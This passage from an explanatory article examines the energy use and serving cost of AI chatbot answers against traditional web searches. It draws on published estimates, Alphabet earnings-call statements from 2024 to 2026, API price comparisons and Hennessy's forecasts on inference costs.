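The figures around 0.3 Wh apply to short text answers. Since late 2024, companies have also offered reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. Every token of that working takes energy, even if the user never sees it. Oviedo and colleagues estimated a median of 3.91 Wh for queries with about 5,000 tokens of output, 13 times their figure for an ordinary query. Bahi estimated 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer, with a range from 1.1 to 34 Wh, although nine of the ten estimates behind this value came from Jegham and colleagues. For a reasoning answer in 2026, de Vries's 3 Wh would, by coincidence, be closer than 0.3 Wh.

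Direct measurements also show a large increase. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared 44 configurations of models with an optional reasoning mode and found that turning it on raised energy use about 3.7 times. Among models that scored above 80% on AIME, a mathematics competition, the chips alone used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware.

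Long inputs also increase the energy used per query. Epoch AI estimated 2.5 Wh for a question about a 10,000-token document and almost 40 Wh for one about a 100,000-token document. The largest figures are for agents, which call a model many times to complete one task. Bahi gives 150 Wh for a task delegated to a coding agent. This figure is based on usage logs from individual analysts and guesses about the energy used to reread stored text, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

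A few heavy requests can therefore account for most of the electricity used. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the most demanding 10% of requests took about 60% of the electricity. A university that multiplied the figure for a typical query by the number of prompts its staff and students typed would underestimate its consumption by a factor of about 3.4. This is partly because a few requests use so much electricity, and partly because a single prompt can set off extra model calls.

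The IEA revised its own estimate in April 2026, in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026). According to the summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, answering all conventional searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh a year, down from the agency's earlier figure of almost 10 TWh. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, sets out the arithmetic as 10 billion queries a day at a generous 1 Wh each. At 0.3 Wh, the total would be about 1.1 TWh. Data centres devoted to AI used 155 TWh in 2025, so even the higher total is only about 2% of their consumption. Ritchie suspects that much of the rest goes to AI built into other services, such as search summaries, social media and advertising, but companies do not publish a breakdown.

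### The search figure that nobody has replaced

Newer comparisons often update the energy figure for the chatbot but keep Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh for a search. After Altman gave his figure, The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* compared the two, and its full headline included the year 2009. Without the year, a reader might conclude that a chatbot answer and a search now use the same amount of energy, when the comparison is between a 2025 chatbot and a 2009 search engine.

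Oviedo and colleagues made the same comparison, but only as a rough historical reference. They thought 0.3 Wh was probably too high for a search today and knew of no newer public figure. If a keyword search now takes 0.03 Wh and a chatbot answer takes 0.3 Wh, the answer still uses ten times as much energy, even though the 3 Wh figure is ten times too high.

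## Did the cost fall as Hennessy predicted?

Hennessy's forecast is easier to test than his tenfold cost estimate because it included a timeframe. In February 2023, he expected the cost of inference to be a problem for a couple of years "at worst", or until about early 2025.

Google began testing generated summaries in its search results in May 2023 and later named them AI Overviews. In April 2024, Sundar Pichai told investors that the machine cost of these answers had fallen by 80% since the tests began. By October, according to Pichai (2024), the cost had fallen by more than 90% in 18 months, while Google had doubled the size of the model. A 90% cut is a tenfold reduction, so if a model twice the size needs twice the arithmetic, the other savings must have come to about a factor of twenty.

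This is the best evidence that Hennessy was right, since it concerns generated answers in Search and falls within his two years. But the starting point probably exaggerates the drop. In 2023 the summaries were an experiment for people who had signed up, and a service with few users can't fill its batches, so more hardware sits idle and each answer costs more.

### Alphabet's figures for 2025 and 2026

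In February 2026, Pichai said on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had lowered "Gemini serving unit costs by 78% over 2025", which made each unit about 4.5 times cheaper. He credited improvements to the models, efficiency and utilization, meaning the share of time that the chips are doing useful work.

In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) in April, Pichai said Google had cut the cost of "core AI responses" in Search by more than 30% since moving AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search feature, to the Gemini 3 model. AI Overviews had switched only in late January, so the saving there took about three months. Pichai did not make clear whether he was comparing the new cost with Gemini 3's cost on its first day or with the cost of the model it replaced. If Gemini 3 was more expensive to run at first, part of the 30% may only have reversed that increase.

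In July, Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode responses had reached their lowest cost since launch, even with more advanced features. He gave no percentage, so the cost may have been only 1% below the previous low. But his statement does mean that newer models had not made an AI Mode response more expensive than it was in 2025.

No comparable figure seems to have followed in October, when coverage of the third-quarter results focused on revenue and spending. According to 网易's Chinese transcript of the earnings call, *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), Pichai promised more efficient versions of Gemini 4 that would help developers with speed and cost.

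| Date of statement | What became cheaper | Reduction | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | queries with AI Overviews, over 18 months | more than 90% | more than 10 |
| February 2026 | a "unit" of Gemini serving, over 2025 | 78% | about 4.5 |
| April 2026 | core AI responses in Search, since Gemini 3 | more than 30% | more than 1.4 |
| July 2026 | AI Mode responses | lowest since launch | not given |

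Multiplying the figures in the last column together may be misleading. It would make an AI answer 63 times cheaper than in 2023 and lower Hennessy's ratio from ten to about one-sixth.

The calculation is wrong for several reasons. The figures describe different products, and the 78% covers Gemini as a whole, including the Gemini app and possibly business use of the model through Google's cloud. The periods they cover also overlap, because AI Mode began using Gemini 3 before the end of 2025. Google has never defined the "unit". If it is a token, answers three times as long would cancel most of the saving. Most importantly, Google publishes no cost for an ordinary search, and ordinary search has changed too, so nobody outside the company can work out a current ratio.

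All of these numbers come from executives speaking to investors, and a company can choose the product and starting date that look best. Still, four statements over nearly two years all describe falling costs, and at least two describe large falls, so the cost of a comparable answer very likely fell a lot.

### How answers became cheaper

The simplest way to cut the cost is to use a smaller model. A sparse model gets some of the same saving while staying large. The usual design, a mixture of experts, contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. In his January 2026 slides, *Hurdles on the road to AGI* (Hennessy, 2026), Hennessy describes this as getting the accuracy of a larger model at the cost of a smaller one. He also notes that cost falls proportionally less than the number of parameters in use. The whole model must still fit in memory,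 and different users' tokens need different experts, so fewer tokens share each transfer of parameters.

Chips have also improved. According to the slides, Google's TPU v7 has 8.4 times the peak arithmetic speed of the TPU v4 and moves data from memory six times as fast. Memory speed matters more while a model is writing, because it is usually the bottleneck then. Newer chips also cost more, so neither multiple measures the saving in money. Alphabet said the next generation's TPU 8i delivers 80% more inference performance per dollar than its predecessor, which would cut the hardware cost of an answer by about 44%.

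In his slides, Hennessy also recommends larger batches, which spread the cost of the hardware over more requests. Higher utilization has a similar effect. If chips that were busy half the time become busy three-quarters of the time, each answer costs a third less, with no change to the model or the hardware.

Caching avoids some of the computation. Many requests begin with the same long instructions, so an operator can process those instructions once and reuse the stored intermediate results. A search company can also save the summary for a popular query and show it again when the query is repeated. Showing a saved summary costs little more than looking up a page, which removes nearly all of the difference Hennessy described for those repeated queries.

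### The argument that an answer now costs less than a search

In June 2025 the programmer Juho Snellman argued in *LLMs are cheap*, a post on snellman.net, that a language model query now cost less than a search. Because companies do not publish their internal costs, Snellman compared the prices they charge developers for access through an API, which lets one program use another company's service. Google charged $35 for a thousand prompts that included a Google search, Bing charged $15 for a thousand searches, and the smaller search engine Brave charged $5. For the language models, Snellman assumed answers of up to 1,000 tokens. A thousand such answers cost 40 cents with Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash model and $8 with OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1.

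Prices from 2026 give a similar picture. Google priced Gemini 4 Argon, a model it released in October, at $2 per million tokens, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That is probably the price of input, because it matches Google's input price for Gemini 3 Pro, whose output cost $12 per million. Assuming the same $12 for Argon, a 50-token question with a 500-token answer costs:

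50 × $2 ÷ 1,000,000 + 500 × $12 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.61 cents

Google charged developers using Gemini 3 models $14 per thousand searches at the start of 2026, or 1.4 cents each. At list prices, developers paid less than half as much for the answer as for a search.

But the 1.4 cents is a list price, and Morgan Stanley estimated in 2023 that a search cost Google one-seventh of that, or 0.2 cents. The price of a search API includes a profit, and it may also be high to discourage rivals from building on Google's results. Token prices include a profit too, but probably a smaller one, because many companies sell access to the same open models and compete on price. If a search still costs Google 0.2 cents, the 0.61 cents for Argon is about three times as much, while an answer from Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 0.04 cents, is a fifth as much. Whether an answer is cheaper than a search therefore depends mostly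 on the model, and Snellman's method can't settle the question for Google.

The method does show that a plain answer from a small model had become very cheap by 2025. A developer could buy one for 0.04 cents, including the provider's margin. Two years earlier, SemiAnalysis had estimated that the computing alone for a ChatGPT reply cost 0.36 cents.

The comparison also leaves out the searches a chatbot needs to answer many questions, such as those about this morning's news or a shop's opening hours, which its training does not include. For such an answer, a developer pays for the tokens and for each search. The Argon example then costs about 2 cents with one search and 4.8 cents with three, or 3.4 times the price of a single search.

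### Several searches behind one question

AI Mode works in this way. It breaks a question into parts and runs a number of searches at once, a technique that Google calls query fan-out, and then the model writes an answer from the results. If *k* is the number of searches and each costs as much as a standard one, then:

cost of an AI Mode answer ÷ cost of a search = k + (cost of generating the text ÷ cost of a search)

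An AI answer that uses five searches would still cost five times as much as a keyword search even if generating the text were free. The real ratio may be lower, since a search made for a model needs no advertisements or page layout, and some of its results may already be cached. The formula still shows why cheaper inference alone can't bring every AI answer down to the cost of a keyword search.

People also use AI Mode differently from traditional search. Alphabet reported that AI Mode queries are three times as long and that a significant portion lead to a follow-up question. The extra length adds little to the cost, because a dozen more words are very few tokens compared with the pages the model reads. Follow-up questions add more, although caching reduces the cost of rereading the conversation.

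Reasoning adds much more to the cost. If Argon wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its 500-token answer, the output would cost 6.6 cents at $12 per million tokens, nearly five times the list price of a search. The cost per answer can therefore rise even as the cost per token falls. The July statement about AI Mode suggests that Google has avoided such a rise on average, perhaps by sending most questions to fast models that do little reasoning.

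Google still rations its more expensive models. Rijo reports that on 9 October 2026 free users of the Gemini app lost access to every model except Flash-Lite, the lightest of three, and that consumers need a paid plan to use Argon in the app or in AI Mode. Google gave no reason for the change. It may want to sell subscriptions, or to reserve chips for paying customers, since Pichai said in July that the company remained "supply constrained".

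### More answers, and far more spending

Usage has grown about as fast as costs have fallen. Customers who use Google's models directly through its API sent 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 32 billion a year later, 4.6 times as many. Growth on that scale uses up the whole of a 78% saving:

4.6 × 0.22 ≈ 1.0

If the cost per token fell by 78% over the same twelve months, Google would have spent as much on this traffic at the end as at the beginning. The periods do not match exactly, and the count leaves out Search and the Gemini app. AI Mode passed 1 billion monthly users by July 2026, and the Gemini app by October.

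Alphabet's capital spending, most of which goes on servers, data centres and networking equipment, has grown faster than that saving could offset. It rose from $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion in the same quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Spending in the 2026 quarter was 121% of the cash the business generated, and Alphabet raised money by selling notes and new shares. In February, the company planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion over 2026. By October, it planned to spend $195 billion to $205 billion that year and significantly more in 2027.

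None of this measures what AI answers in Search cost. The same equipment trains new models and serves Google's cloud customers, whose spending more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion a quarter, and Alphabet does not publish how much of the cost goes to each use. Servers also last for years, and a cost per query includes only their depreciation, not their full purchase price. Alphabet's quarterly depreciation rose 49% to $8.4 billion while its capital spending rose 114%, and most of the cost of the new machines has yet to be deducted from its profits.

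So far, the division that includes Search has not had the collapse in margins that some people feared in 2023. Its operating margin in the third quarter was about 41%, up from 34% in 2022, based on profit and revenue figures from Rijo and from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Some of this increase is due to accounting, because Alphabet reports $7.7 billion of shared AI research separately. Charging all of that to the division would lower the margin to 33%, close to the 2022 level.

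Revenue may now be a harder problem than cost. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) reports that AI Mode earns less per query than traditional search, though Google has not said how much less. Searches grew at their fastest rate in five years, yet growth in search revenue slowed from 17% to 12%. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, attributed the slowdown partly to AI Mode, and also to currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending. He also said most AI Mode queries are additional to the searches people already made. If so, Google loses little existing revenue but has to pay for many answers that earn little or nothing.

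### Hennessy's warning in 2026

By January 2026, Hennessy had moved on to total spending. He warned in a slide that the power and cost of inference "could swamp" those of training by the end of the year or sooner. His reasoning was probably based on the arithmetic each requires. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and inference takes two. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, inference therefore takes more arithmetic than training did once the model has processed 90 trillion. Google's API customers use 32 billion tokens a minute, which adds up to 90 trillion in about two days.

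That traffic is spread over several models, many of them small, and caching avoids some of the computation. Developing a model also involves experiments and further training that can cost more than the main training run. Hennessy's warning is therefore plausible, but companies do not publish the figures needed to confirm it.

Hennessy still recommended smaller models, but he had become less confident about hardware. The slides describe the easy gains from specialised AI chips as "largely harvested" and put the growth in demand for computing at fourfold a year, about twice the rate at which GPUs, the most widely used AI chips, improve. Large gains had not stopped, since Google announced the TPU 8i three months later with 80% more performance per dollar. But that gain is much smaller than a fourfold increase in demand.

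The warning is consistent with his 2023 forecast. The forecast concerned the cost of a single exchange, which did fall quickly, while the slides concern the total cost of all exchanges. The slides do not mention the tenfold figure, and if Hennessy has publicly revised it since 2023, the revision has not spread as widely as the original.
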